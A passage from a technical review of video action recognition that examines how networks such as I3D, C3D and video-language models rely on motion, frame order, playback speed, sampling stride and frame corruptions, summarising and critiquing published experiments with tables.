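| Kinetics, reversed | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| Something-Something, normal | 45.8% | 34.4% |
| Something-Something, reversed | 15.2% | 35.2% |

I2D has no filter that could detect direction, so its accuracy should not depend on frame order. The small differences probably come from two pooling layers that still combine neighbouring time steps.

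On Kinetics, I3D's overall accuracy was the same whether videos were played forwards or backwards. It may still have used motion, since features such as the speed or rhythm of a movement are the same in reverse. These features may account for some of its advantage of about 4 points over I2D.

Reversing the videos cut I3D's accuracy on Something-Something by two thirds, to 15.2%. Part of this drop is an artefact of the scoring. Some reversed videos show a different class in the same dataset. For example, a video of a cup being pushed shows it being pulled when reversed. If I3D predicts that class, its answer is correct for the reversed video, but the test counts it as an error. The drop is therefore strong evidence that I3D uses frame order on this dataset, but it only weakly supports the claim that reversal confuses the network.

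Xie and colleagues also examined the weights of I3D after training on Kinetics. Each filter had started with the same weights for every frame it covered. In the lower layers, training left the weights close to zero for all but the middle frame, so those filters worked almost like 2D filters. In the higher layers, the weights were spread more widely across frames. Networks with 3D filters only in the upper layers were also often more accurate than those with 3D filters only in the lower layers, for the same amount of computation. These results count against the idea, suggested by the comparison with primate brain recordings in *STSBench*, that the early layers of a Kinetics recogniser act mainly as motion detectors.

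A network might ignore the direction of time because its training never rewarded using it, or because the network is bad at detecting it. *Video Time* (Ghodrati, Gavves and Snoek, 2018) tested the second possibility by training networks to tell whether a UCF101 video was running forwards or backwards. C3D was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An LSTM on top of a 2D network reached 67.5%, and the paper's own design reached 79.4%, so the videos contain cues to direction that C3D failed to learn.

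The set-up may have put C3D at a disadvantage, however, because Ghodrati and colleagues took the 16 input frames from across the whole video, and C3D was designed for consecutive frames. C3D also outperformed the LSTM when the task was to name the action in Something-Something videos, scoring 28.2% against 15.7%.

### Which actions need time

The difference between Kinetics and Something-Something raises the question of which actions depend on time. A network's accuracy cannot answer this, because the network may not use all the timing information in a video. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) therefore asked people to name the actions in shuffled videos.

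Playing shuffled frames one after another creates false movement, because the viewer tries to connect them. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues avoided this by showing successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen, with the other half black. The result looks like a slide show, in which viewers see all the frames but no motion. Viewers chose the action from a list of 5 to 15 related classes, such as other kinds of cooking for a video of a barbecue.

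A class counted as temporal if viewers scored above 70% on the normal videos and shuffling the frames lowered the score by more than 40 percentage points in Kinetics, or more than 60 in Something-Something. The temporal set also included classes that viewers often confused with these, for a total of 32 of the 400 classes in Kinetics and 18 of the 174 in Something-Something. These proportions aren't comparable because the thresholds differ, but a larger share of Something-Something classes had big drops. Even in Something-Something, viewers could name many of the actions from shuffled frames.

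Ski jumping dropped the most, by 73 points, because viewers confused it with other kinds of skiing. Sneezing dropped by 47 points, and viewers took it for yawning or nose-blowing. In classes like these, the clothing, objects and background are much the same, and only the movement differs. For comparison, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues randomly picked 50 static classes, including "mowing lawn", from those that shuffling hardly affected. One class, "lifting up one end of something, then letting it drop down", appears on both of their lists.

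They then gave each network a temporal score, which is its average accuracy on the temporal classes minus its average accuracy on the static ones. The subtraction is meant to cancel out differences in general ability between networks.

| Network, on colour frames | Accuracy | Temporal score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| R2D, a 2D network applied to each frame | 31.8% | 1.1 |
| I3D | 51.5% | 3.6 |
| R(2+1)D, with separate filters for space and time | 44.6% | 4.2 |
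| R3D, a 3D version of R2D | 50.5% | 5.2 |

The networks with temporal filters had higher temporal scores than R2D, as expected if the classes depend on time. I3D had the best accuracy but the lowest temporal score of those three. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues attribute this to I3D being initialised from a network trained on photographs, which they think biases it towards classes that a photograph can identify. That is plausible, but I3D also has a different architecture from the other two, so the table cannot confirm it.

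A test set of mostly static classes will make any recogniser look insensitive to frame order. This partly explains the identical forward and backward scores on Kinetics. Average accuracy can also hide large effects on a few classes, since total failure on 32 of 400 equally common classes would lower it by at most 8 percentage points.

### Motion without appearance

The tests so far remove motion, but Ilic and colleagues built a version of UCF101 that keeps motion and removes appearance cues. They filled a frame with random coloured noise, estimated the optical flow between successive frames of the real video, and moved the noise according to that flow. Any single frame is noise, but a moving person becomes visible when the video plays. A 2D network trained on single frames of these videos scored 1.1%, which is what guessing would give.

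The same network scored 29.4% on single optical flow images, because a map of what is moving also shows the person's outline. So when a recogniser does better with optical flow as input, the gain does not come only from motion.

Ten people practised on 20 of the noise videos and then sorted others into five classes, such as lunges and pull-ups, which are hard to tell apart from a single frame. They were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% on normal video. Ilic and colleagues also tested 11 recognition networks, including several 3D ones, and all did notably worse on the noise videos than on normal ones. The networks had also been trained on noise videos, so lack of practice does not explain the drop.

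In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) showed 22 people labelled examples of normal video only, with no practice on the noise videos. They then tested them on the noise videos and on a harder version made of sparse dots, with more dots flickering in the background. Accuracy was 98.9% on normal video, 84.0% on noise and 78.7% on dots. Kumar and Giese also tested networks trained on normal video, including I3D and SlowFast, and found large drops in accuracy on both kinds of appearance-free video.

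A model with two X3D networks, one for colour frames and one for optical flow, got better results. The flow network was critical for the improvement on appearance-free videos. This suggests that a 3D network can recognise actions by their motion if another program has already extracted that motion, and that the difficult part is learning to extract it from the pixels of ordinary training videos.

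Removing appearance has the same weakness as freezing a video. The unfamiliar texture of noise may disrupt the early filters of a network trained on normal frames, whether or not it normally uses motion. A low score on noise videos therefore shows that the network cannot classify videos from motion alone, but it may still use motion to classify ordinary videos.

### The "time blindness" of video-language models

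The most extreme result of this kind concerns video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) hid words, objects and moving scenes in 451 videos of black-and-white noise. For the words and objects, the noise inside the hidden shape moves one way and the noise around it moves the opposite way. A single frame shows only noise, but a viewer sees the shape as soon as the video plays. Six people identified about 98% of the contents, while more than two dozen models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

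Upadhyay and colleagues tested three people and four of the models at different frame rates to check whether the models' software had sampled too few frames.

| Frames per second | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 12.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Each of the four models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When motion was the only cue, people did much worse at low frame rates. The noise moves further between frames at these rates, which probably makes it hard to match each speck with its next position. The models' scores did not change with the frame rate, so sparse sampling does not explain their failure.

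Fine-tuning two of the models on 400 such videos left them at 0%. Drawing the edges of the moving regions onto the frames with a standard optical-flow program raised GPT-4o from 0% to 59.1% and a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to 51.5%. The models could identify many of the shapes once another program had compared the frames. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architecture cannot extract information carried purely by motion. The fine-tuning result only weakly supports such a general claim, because 400 videos is a small training set for learning a new visual skill.

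Upadhyay and colleagues tested no 3D convolutional networks, so their 0% result is weak evidence about C3D or X3D. The appearance-free version of UCF101 is the better guide to those networks. A model that condenses each frame before comparing it with the others, as *SlowFast-LLaVA* does, may already have lost the positions of individual specks of noise. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

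### Do recognisers use motion only marginally?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that recognisers "rely on motion information only marginally". The later paper *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) also describes excessive reliance on static cues as a continuing problem. It distinguishes background bias, where the scene drives the prediction, from single-frame bias, where one frame is enough. It attributes the problem partly to training videos in which certain scenes and movements nearly always occur together.

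Recognition on UCF101 and Kinetics depends fairly little on the information in motion and frame order. C3D lost only 5 to 9 points without the real motion, and I3D did equally well on Kinetics whether the videos played forwards or backwards. On Something-Something, however, I3D depends heavily on frame order.

The claim is also too strong as a prediction of what happens when motion changes. In Hwang and colleagues' own test, the networks misclassified 31% to 38% of still clips taken from videos they had classified correctly. Someone running a recogniser on real footage will get those wrong labels whether the cause is missing information or an unfamiliar input.

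How much a network relies on frame order also depends on its training data. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues trained the same design, R(2+1)D, once on temporal classes and once on static ones, and then shuffled the frames at test time. The network trained on temporal classes lost much more accuracy. It had also learned more useful features. With only its last layer retrained on ten new classes, it did much better than the other network when those classes were temporal and about equally well when they were static.

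## What happens when playback speed or sampling rate changes

Freezing and shuffling are extreme changes. In practice, a recogniser is more likely to receive a video that runs somewhat too fast or too slow, or frames sampled at an unfamiliar spacing. Experiments on these milder changes have found accuracy losses from about 2 to 28 percentage points.

### Four networks at fifteen speeds

Ganesh and colleagues tested C3D, I3D, TSN and a 2D network followed by an LSTM on HMDB51 and UCF101. They trained each network at normal speed, then resampled the test videos to α times normal speed, using 15 values of α from 0.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. The standard deviation in the table measures how much a network's accuracy varied across the 15 speeds.

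| Network | HMDB51 accuracy at normal speed | HMDB51 standard deviation, in points | UCF101 accuracy at normal speed | UCF101 standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 49.41% | 3.11 | 78.35% | 2.67 |
| I3D | 60.92% | 3.55 | 88.95% | 6.00 |
| TSN | 44.12% | 0.79 | 77.40% | 1.02 |
| 2D network with LSTM | 45.36% | 0.64 | 78.91% | 0.62 |

The two 3D networks, C3D and I3D, varied several times as much as the two networks that process frames separately. Ganesh and colleagues also report overall ranges of about 18 points for the 3D networks and about 4 points for the other two, but those figures include versions they retrained at other speeds.

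For the ordinary networks alone, the standard deviations give a rough estimate of how much accuracy varied with speed. On UCF101, I3D's standard deviation of 6.00 across 15 values means that its accuracy differed by at least 11 points between its best and worst speeds. The LSTM model's standard deviation was 0.62, so its accuracy differed by at most about 3.4 points.

I3D's results vary widely on UCF101, even though appearance cues are often enough to recognise the actions in that dataset. This may be because I3D needs the expected motion even for actions that a single frame would identify.

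A network's accuracy can vary less with playback speed and still be lower overall. Averaged over all speeds on HMDB51, I3D was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the LSTM model, 45.1% for C3D and 43.1% for TSN. I3D would still have given the most correct labels to someone who couldn't control the speed of incoming videos.

I3D was pretrained on Kinetics and C3D on Sports-1M, while the other two networks were pretrained only on photographs. Some of the difference in stability may come from this pretraining rather than from the 3D filters.

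### Which actions suffered most

For each class in HMDB51, Ganesh and colleagues report the largest difference in accuracy that a change of speed produced. A few of the classes show how much it varied:

| Class | C3D | I3D | TSN | 2D network with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump | 23.3 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| flic_flac (a backward handspring) | 50.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| hug | 33.3 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
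| laugh | 6.67 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| golf | 3.33 | 6.67 | 13.3 | 6.67 |
| Average of all 51 classes | 17.52 | 21.50 | 8.69 | 8.56 |

The differences for single classes are all multiples of 3.33 points, or one thirtieth, which implies 30 test videos per class. The overall accuracies are consistent with this. For example, C3D's 49.41% is 756 correct out of 1,530 videos, which is 30 videos for each of 51 classes. The 50-point difference for "jump" is therefore 15 videos, and the 3.33-point difference for "golf" is one video.

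With so few videos, chance can produce a sizeable difference. The overall accuracy of TSN and the LSTM model hardly changed with speed, yet their accuracy per class still differed by about 8.6 points on average, or two or three videos. A 10-point difference in one class is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity to speed. The 50-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance, even though it is the largest among some 200 combinations of class and network.

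It is not entirely clear how Ganesh and colleagues calculated these differences. They describe comparing four ranges of speed, such as 0.2 to 0.6. But the class averages printed beside the differences are all multiples of 1/450, which fits averaging over 15 separate speeds with 30 videos at each. If the differences are between the best and worst of 15 speeds, chance inflates them more than it would with four ranges. It is also unclear whether the slowed videos behind the class results contained repeated frames or blends of neighbouring frames, because Ganesh and colleagues used both methods.

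A small difference in accuracy between speeds can mean that a model recognises an action reliably at every speed, or that it rarely recognises it at all. C3D was reliable on "golf", with an average accuracy of 93.8%, perhaps because a golf course and a club are good appearance cues. I3D's accuracy on "kick" differed by only 10 points, but it averaged 2.9%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Similarly low accuracy may explain the result for "laugh", where C3D averaged only 25.1% and I3D averaged 73.1%.

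No single speed was best for every class, even within one network. The LSTM model did best on "hug" when videos were sped up, but speeding them up made it worse on "sword". I3D labelled one video of a hug correctly at normal speed but wrongly when it was slowed down or sped up. Choosing one playback speed for all videos would therefore not fix these errors.

### What else changed with the speed

Changing α also changed how much of the video each network received. At 25 frames per second, C3D's clip covers 0.64 seconds at normal speed and 1.92 seconds at α = 3. At α = 0.2 it covers about an eighth of a second, and the 16 inputs contain only about four different frames, most repeated five times. The slowest test is therefore close to the still-clip test, in which C3D lost 25 points on UCF101.

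Ganesh and colleagues attribute the sharp drops at both the slowest and the fastest speeds mainly to repeated frames. Repeated frames can explain the drops at the slowest speeds, but at α = 3 the sampling rule takes every third frame and repeats none. The drop there needs another explanation, such as objects moving further between sampled frames.

Looping, rather than the faster motion, may also have caused some of I3D's errors at high speed. For I3D, Ganesh and colleagues first took 250 frames from each video and looped any video that was shorter. If the network then used its usual 64-frame clip, α = 3 required 192 frames, or 7.7 seconds at 25 frames per second, and any shorter video would jump back to its start partway through the clip. At normal speed, this would happen only in videos shorter than 2.56 seconds.

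The comparison with TSN has a similar problem. Slowing the video confined C3D to one brief moment, but probably not TSN, which took its frames from three segments spread over the whole video. TSN's stability may be due as much to that sampling as to its lack of 3D filters. The LSTM model is a better comparison for I3D, because both started from the same kind of 250-frame stretch.

Of the 15 speeds, four are slower than normal and ten are faster, so the standard deviation mostly reflects performance on sped-up video. A network that fails badly only on very slow video could still have a modest standard deviation.

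Another result helps separate two possible causes of the losses, the mismatch with training and the frame spacing itself. Ganesh and colleagues trained some versions of C3D and I3D at a fixed factor, such as 0.4 or 2.5, and applied the same factor at test time, on top of the change to the test video. When the test video ran at a fifth of normal speed, every version therefore received input five times slower than its training input. If only the mismatch mattered, their losses should have been about equal.

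On the slowest videos, the versions trained at 1.5 and 2.5 did better than those trained at 0.4 and 0.8. The version trained at 2.5 received each frame about twice, while the version trained at 0.4 received each frame about twelve times. On videos at three times normal speed, the versions trained at 0.4 and 0.8 did best. They took small steps through the sped-up video, while the others skipped many frames. So very small and very large steps between frames both hurt performance, apart from any mismatch with training.

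The slowed videos also differ from real slow motion because they contain repeated or blended frames. The experiment therefore shows how these networks handle resampled files, but is weaker evidence of how they handle people who move slowly.

### Changing the stride without changing the file

Changing the recogniser's sampling stride avoids repeated frames, because a larger stride takes frames that are further apart. *Diverse Temporal Aggregation and Depthwise Spatiotemporal Factorization for Efficient Video Classification* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested two 3D networks of similar size, X3D-M and the paper's own VoV3D-M, at strides of 5, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Both had been trained on Kinetics-400 with 16-frame clips at a stride of 5, and neither was retrained for the other strides.

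At the training stride, X3D-M reached 75.1% and VoV3D-M 74.7%. Both lost accuracy at other strides, but VoV3D-M lost less. Lee and colleagues plot the losses as curves without listing the values, so the ranking of the two networks is clearer than the size of either loss.

The VoV3D paper attributes the model's advantage to its building blocks. Each block applies several temporal filters in a row and then joins all the intermediate results. The first result draws on three frames, the next on five, and so on, which gives later layers features covering several lengths of time. If an action runs faster than in training, one of the shorter features may still fit it. This explanation is plausible, but VoV3D also splits its 3D filters into separate spatial and temporal ones, and the stride test does not show which of the two changes produced the advantage.

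A longer stride also makes each clip cover more time. At 25 frames per second, a clip covers 3.2 seconds at a stride of 5 and about ten seconds, the length of a whole Kinetics video, at a stride of 16. The extra context should help recognition, so the loss from the larger shifts may be greater than the curves show. But clips from the same video would then contain almost the same frames, so averaging their predictions would help less than usual.

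*3D CNNs with Adaptive Temporal Feature Resolutions* tested the opposite change, a smaller stride. It trained 3D networks on Mini-Kinetics, a 200-class subset of Kinetics, using 32 frames at a stride of 2, then changed the stride, the number of frames or both at test time. Two of the networks had an extra module that merges similar time steps inside the network, so that a slow scene needs less computation. R(2+1)D is the only network tested both with and without the module.

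| Test input | Recorded frames covered | Shift compared with training | SlowFast | R(2+1)D | R(2+1)D with the module | 3D ResNet with the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames, stride 2 (as in training) | 64 | same | 69.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| 32 frames, stride 1 | 32 | half | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| 64 frames, stride 1 | 64 | half | 72.1% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| 64 frames, stride 2 | 128 | same | 74.6% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 74.8% |

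Halving the stride lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the number of frames stayed at 32. With 64 frames, which restored the original span, accuracy rose above its starting value even though the shift between frames was still half of what the networks had learned from. So the loss of 2 points probably came from the shorter span, and the smaller shift did little harm. (The extra frames may also have brought some benefit that hid a small loss.)

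This agrees with the Gaussian example, in which halving the shift weakened the filter's response much less than doubling it did. The Mini-Kinetics test included no stride larger than the training stride, so it does not contradict the losses Lee and colleagues found.

Networks with the module were robust to changes of frame rate, as the paper says, but R(2+1)D without the module lost the same 1.9 points when the stride was halved, so the test is no evidence that the module made them robust. More usefully, the paper reports that in a deeper network the module merged 32 time steps into fewer than 12 on average for "presenting weather forecast" and more than 20 for "playing ice hockey". Some actions evidently need closely spaced frames more than others, which is one reason a change of stride need not affect all classes equally.

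### Using fewer frames from the same video

In the tests above, changing the speed or stride usually also changed how much of the video the network received. Zhang and colleagues avoided this with uniform sampling, so 4 frames cover the same stretch of video as 16 but are four times as far apart.

One study trained the 2D network TSM on 16 frames per video from Something-Something v1, then tested it with 4, 8 and 16 frames. A network given 4 frames is likely to do worse anyway, because it has less information. To find out how much worse, the study also trained a separate network for each number of frames.

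| Frames at test | Network trained on 16 frames | Network trained on the same number as at test | Loss from the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.60% | 39.71% | 19.11 points |
| 8 | 37.36% | 45.63% | 8.27 points |
| 16 | 48.55% | 48.55% | none |

The first network, trained on 16 frames, scored almost 28 points lower when tested on 4. About 9 of those points were lost to having fewer frames, since the network trained on 4 frames also scored about 9 points below the one trained and tested on 16. The other 19 were lost to the mismatch between the number of frames in training and in testing. Zhang and colleagues call this effect Temporal Frequency Deviation.

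The same thing happened in the other direction. The network trained on 16 frames, after further training on 4, scored 39.95% with 4 frames but only 28.96% with 16. Having four times as many frames, with smaller shifts between them, did not make up for the unfamiliar spacing.

By contrast, doubling the number of frames improved accuracy on Mini-Kinetics. The change there was only twofold, and Kinetics classes depend less on movement than Something-Something classes do. Zhang and colleagues also found a weaker effect on Kinetics-400 and HMDB51, which they explain in the same way.

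A larger network did not solve the problem. With 4 frames at test, the mismatch lowered accuracy by 15.5 points in an 18-layer TSM, 19.1 in a 50-layer one and 18.6 in a 101-layer one. The drop was smaller in the 18-layer network partly because its accuracy without the mismatch was already lower.

TSM has no 3D filters, so its figures cannot be applied directly to C3D or X3D. However, Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on SlowFast. They trained it with 64 frames in the Fast pathway, tested it with 16 and 32, and again found a clear gap between it and networks trained for those frame counts. They also found a gap for Uniformer, a video transformer. Sensitivity to frame spacing is therefore not unique to 3D convolution, and a network can acquire it from any layers that learn to combine neighbouring frames.

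### How much of the loss comes from normalisation

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stored averages and variances used in normalisation cause much of the loss, and one of their later experiments gives some support for this. They propose training one network on inputs of 4, 8 and 16 frames together, with separate normalisation values for each frame count. For comparison, they trained a version that shared one set of values among all three counts.

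| Frames at test | Ordinary network trained on 16 frames | Trained on all three counts, shared normalisation | Trained on all three counts, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.60% | 35.79% | 42.85% |
| 8 | 37.36% | 46.80% | 48.20% |
| 16 | 48.55% | 44.62% | 50.79% |

Separate normalisation added about 7 points at 4 frames and 6 points at 16, so normalisation probably matters. But at 4 frames, the version with shared normalisation had already gained 15 points over the ordinary network. Most of the improvement there came without separate normalisation, which suggests that the filters also have to adapt to the wider frame spacing.

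The experiment does not show exactly how much of the accuracy loss comes from mismatched stored statistics. The shared averages came from a mixture of all three frame counts, so they already fitted 4-frame input better than the ordinary network's averages did. The separate sets also included both stored statistics and learned constants that rescale each channel. A more direct test would keep all the ordinary network's weights, recalculate only its stored averages and variances on 4-frame input, and measure how much accuracy returns.

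### Judging speed is a different task

A network whose labels change with playback speed does not necessarily have any usable sense of how fast the video is running. Recognising actions at different speeds and judging speed in fact require opposite behaviour. Let V be a video and V_k the same video sped up k times. If c gives the action and g gives the playback speed, then ideally

$$c(V_k) = c(V), \qquad g(V_k) = k\, g(V)$$

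The action label should stay the same, while the speed estimate should rise in proportion. A network that averages its predictions over single frames can come close to the first goal without any ability to do the second. (The first equation has exceptions. Speed helps to tell walking from running, so a recogniser that ignored it entirely would confuse some classes.)

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, studied how well models judge speed. Their first task was to detect whether the playback speed changes in the middle third of a two-second clip. Speeding up a recording raises its pitch and slowing it down lowers it, so they used the sound of online videos to collect over 8,000 training examples. They then trained a video transformer to detect the change from the pictures alone.

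It was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a simple optical-flow method and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from 2025. The test included only clips where four human annotators agreed with the label taken from the sound, so it probably left out the hardest cases.

The second task was to estimate the playback speed itself. Wu and colleagues had few videos with reliable speed labels, so they trained their estimator mostly with the rule for g given above. They sped up a video k times, ran the estimator on both versions and penalised it if the second estimate was not k times the first:

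$$L = \big[\log g(V_k) - \log\big(k\, g(V)\big)\big]^2$$

This teaches the estimator only relative speed, because doubling all its estimates would leave L unchanged. A few videos with known speeds set the scale. The estimator works in three rounds because its estimates are more accurate near normal speed. For example, if it estimates that a video runs at a tenth of normal speed, it speeds the video up tenfold and estimates again.

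They tested it on 111 videos whose titles or descriptions state the playback speed. Correlation measures how closely the estimates follow the true speeds, with 1 being perfect. The typical error is a factor, so an error of 2 means the estimate is twice or half the true speed.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.880 | 1.64 |
| Estimator trained for the task | 0.735 | 1.91 |
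| Pulse-of-Motion, an earlier estimator | 0.508 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.426 | 4.80 |

The people could adjust the playback with a slider until the motion looked natural, and took about 40 seconds per video. Giving Gemini 2.5 the same repeated rounds as the trained estimator raised its correlation to 0.552. Wu and colleagues report that their models make mistakes when a video contains little motion or when people deliberately move slowly. The second kind of mistake is hard to avoid, because someone miming slow motion can produce nearly the same frames as a slowed-down video of someone moving normally.

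A model that answers questions about speed poorly may still contain the information needed to answer them. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) joined a language model to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They showed it two copies of a clip in one picture, playing at the same or different speeds, and asked it to compare them. There were three possible answers, so guessing would give 33.3%.

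After ordinary training on captions and questions, the combined model scored 33.7%. A simple linear classifier using V-JEPA's output got 86.7% right on the same clips, so information about speed was available to the language model, but it did not use it. The model gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time. This consistency is a failure when the question is about speed, but it would be desirable if the question were about what the person was doing.

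Kim and colleagues then added training questions about altered videos, with answers that depend on the alteration rather than the video's content. This raised the score on the speed comparison to 92.8%. Across six sets of new test questions, their finished models averaged 94.5% to 96.3%, while other models with public weights averaged 43.5% to 55.5%.

That gap is larger than the actual difference in speed perception. The six sets also include questions about direction and camera movement. Their wording comes from the same program that generated the training questions, which the other models had never encountered. A V-JEPA model trained without the added questions averaged 64.3%, so its architecture and other training account for part of the lead.

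Two other results are better evidence that the models learned something general about speed. One test showed a short central part of a clip and then the whole clip, so that the motion changed speed halfway. The training included no speed questions of this form. Kim and colleagues' models scored 92.5% to 99.2%, compared with 19.4% to 51.9% for the other models. The added training also raised a small model's scores on speed questions in two existing benchmarks, by 62.9 points in TOMATO and 21.8 in TempCompass.

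## What dropped, frozen and corrupted frames do to accuracy

The speed and stride tests changed the frame spacing throughout a video but left the images intact. Faults in real footage may affect only half a second of a ten-second video, and they often damage pixels as well as timing.

### How frames go missing

Video travels over a network in packets, small blocks of data that can arrive late or not at all when the network is congested. A live stream usually can't wait for a replacement, so the decoder works with what it has. A player that can wait shows the last frame until more data arrives, and the viewer sees a freeze. (A recogniser that reads the downloaded file never receives that pause, but one that reads a recording of the screen does.)

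Some frames are dropped deliberately. Yi, Yang and colleagues note in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) that a camera system with limited bandwidth may send fewer frames per second than the training videos had. Re-encoding a file to make it smaller can also lower the frame rate, and usually removes fine detail.

One lost packet can damage many frames, because a compressed file stores most frames as changes from earlier ones. Suppose a file stores a complete picture every 30 frames, starting at frame 0, and a packet holding part of frame 10 goes missing. The decoder builds frame 11 from the damaged frame 10, then frame 12 from frame 11, and the fault persists until frame 30. This damages 20 frames, more than the length of a 16-frame clip. The stored changes include instructions to shift patches of the picture, so the damage can also drift across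 the screen and look like motion.

Flipped bits can spread in the same way, or stop the decoder altogether. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (2026) describes a program that identifies the action in a still picture from the file's raw bytes. Missing bytes did more harm than flipped bits because they shifted every later byte. At the heaviest levels of damage, ordinary decoding always failed, so a conventional recogniser would have no picture to work with.

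| Fault | Effect on pixels | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower recording rate | none | wider, even gaps |
| Dropped frames, gap closed | none | a jump |
| Freeze | none, but copies replace some frames | a stop, then a jump |
| Black frame | one picture lost | none |
| Lost packet or flipped bits | damage, often over many frames | none if the decoder still outputs every frame |
| Re-encoding at lower quality | less detail | none unless the frame rate also changes |

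### Absolute and relative robustness

Networks start from different accuracies, so the size of a drop can be misleading on its own. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, use two scores. Let A_c be a network's accuracy on clean videos and A_{p,s} its accuracy under a perturbation p (a fault such as freezing) at severity s, both in per cent. Absolute and relative robustness are

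$$\gamma^a_{p,s} = 1 - \frac{A_c - A_{p,s}}{100}, \qquad \gamma^r_{p,s} = 1 - \frac{A_c - A_{p,s}}{A_c}$$

A score of 1 means no loss. Averaging over the severities gives one score per perturbation.

In one of Yi and colleagues' tests, a lower frame rate cut I3D's accuracy from 58.5% to 49.0%. The drop is 9.5 points, so absolute robustness is 1 − 0.095 = 0.905. Relative robustness is 1 − 9.5/58.5 = 0.838, so I3D kept about 84% of its original accuracy. A 9.5-point drop from 80% would give the same absolute robustness but a relative robustness of 0.881.

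Yi and colleagues use an equivalent pair of numbers. With N_c kinds of corruption and N_s severity levels, they average the accuracy CA over all of them and divide by the clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\sum_{s=1}^{N_s} CA_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{CA_{\text{clean}}}$$

A network can have a high relative score (rPC) and still be inaccurate. When Yi and colleagues trained a 3D network only on foggy videos, its rPC was 100.5%, but its accuracy was only about 42% with or without corruption. The same network trained on clean videos had a lower rPC of 83.4% but was 65.8% accurate under corruption.

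### Lower frame rates and transmission errors

Yi and colleagues built two test sets, Mini Kinetics-C from 200 Kinetics classes and Mini SSV2-C from 87 Something-Something v2 classes. Each has 12 corruptions at five severity levels. Six, such as fog and changed contrast, depend only on single frames. The other six, which they call temporal, are motion blur, two kinds of compression, bit errors, packet loss and frame-rate conversion.

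Every network was trained on clean videos and tested on one 32-frame clip per video. The table gives the accuracy points lost, averaged over the five severities, with Mini Kinetics-C before the slash and Mini SSV2-C after it. S3D is a variant of I3D that needs less computation, TAM is a 2D network that mixes features from neighbouring frames, and TimeSformer is a video transformer.

| Network | Frame-rate conversion | Bit errors | Packet loss |
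|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 1.1 / 10.7 | 9.5 / 14.4 | 6.5 / 7.4 |
| I3D | 1.6 / 9.5 | 11.1 / 14.2 | 7.6 / 7.2 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 1.1 / 10.1 | 10.8 / 13.7 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| SlowFast | 0.7 / 11.6 | 12.5 / 12.6 | 7.0 / 6.9 |
| X3D-M | 1.6 / 10.4 | 11.3 / 11.5 | 6.7 / 6.0 |
| TAM | 1.9 / 11.9 | 11.0 / 13.9 | 7.2 / 7.5 |
| TimeSformer | 1.1 / 3.4 | 10.7 / 13.8 | 6.8 / 8.5 |

On the Something-Something videos, models lost 3.4 to 11.9 points of accuracy under frame-rate conversion and 11.5 to 14.4 under bit errors. Only TimeSformer was at the low end of the frame-rate range, while the 3D networks lost about 10 points each.

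In Yi and colleagues' tests, frame-rate conversion hurt models trained on Mini SSV2 much more than models trained on Mini Kinetics. The gap was much smaller for bit errors, which still lowered the Mini Kinetics models' accuracy by about 10 to 12 points, and it disappeared for packet loss. Compression hurt the Mini Kinetics models more. Under H.265 with a fixed quality setting, the five 3D networks in the table lost 9.0 to 11.4 points on Mini Kinetics and only 4.0 to 6.9 on Mini SSV2. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that models trained on Mini Kinetics handle all temporal corruptions well and that models trained on Mini SSV2 are more sensitive to them.

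This pattern helps separate the effects of timing from those of damaged pixels. Frame-rate conversion mainly changes timing, and it hurts most where the classes depend on movement. Heavy compression mainly removes detail, so it hurts most where objects and backgrounds identify the class. Packet loss and bit errors damage the picture but can also create false movement, which may explain why they harm both kinds of recognition. Motion blur also combines the two effects, and it lowered I3D's accuracy by 14.0 points on Mini Kinetics and 22.2 on Mini SSV2.

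The small loss of accuracy on Mini Kinetics when the frame rate changed is weak evidence that those networks tolerate larger changes. They all took 32 frames spread across the whole video. An eight-second video at 25 frames per second has 200 frames, so the software takes roughly every sixth. At half the frame rate it has 100, so the software takes roughly every third. Either way, successive input frames are about a quarter of a second apart, so the network receives nearly the same clip as before.

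Short videos lack this protection. At 6 frames per second, an eight-second video has 48 frames, enough for 32 different ones, but a four-second video has only 24, so the software must repeat some. Mini SSV2 videos last three to five seconds, so many may have contained repeated frames at the higher severities. The 10-point losses may therefore come partly from this repetition and partly from the dataset's reliance on movement.

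### Skips, shuffles and freezes

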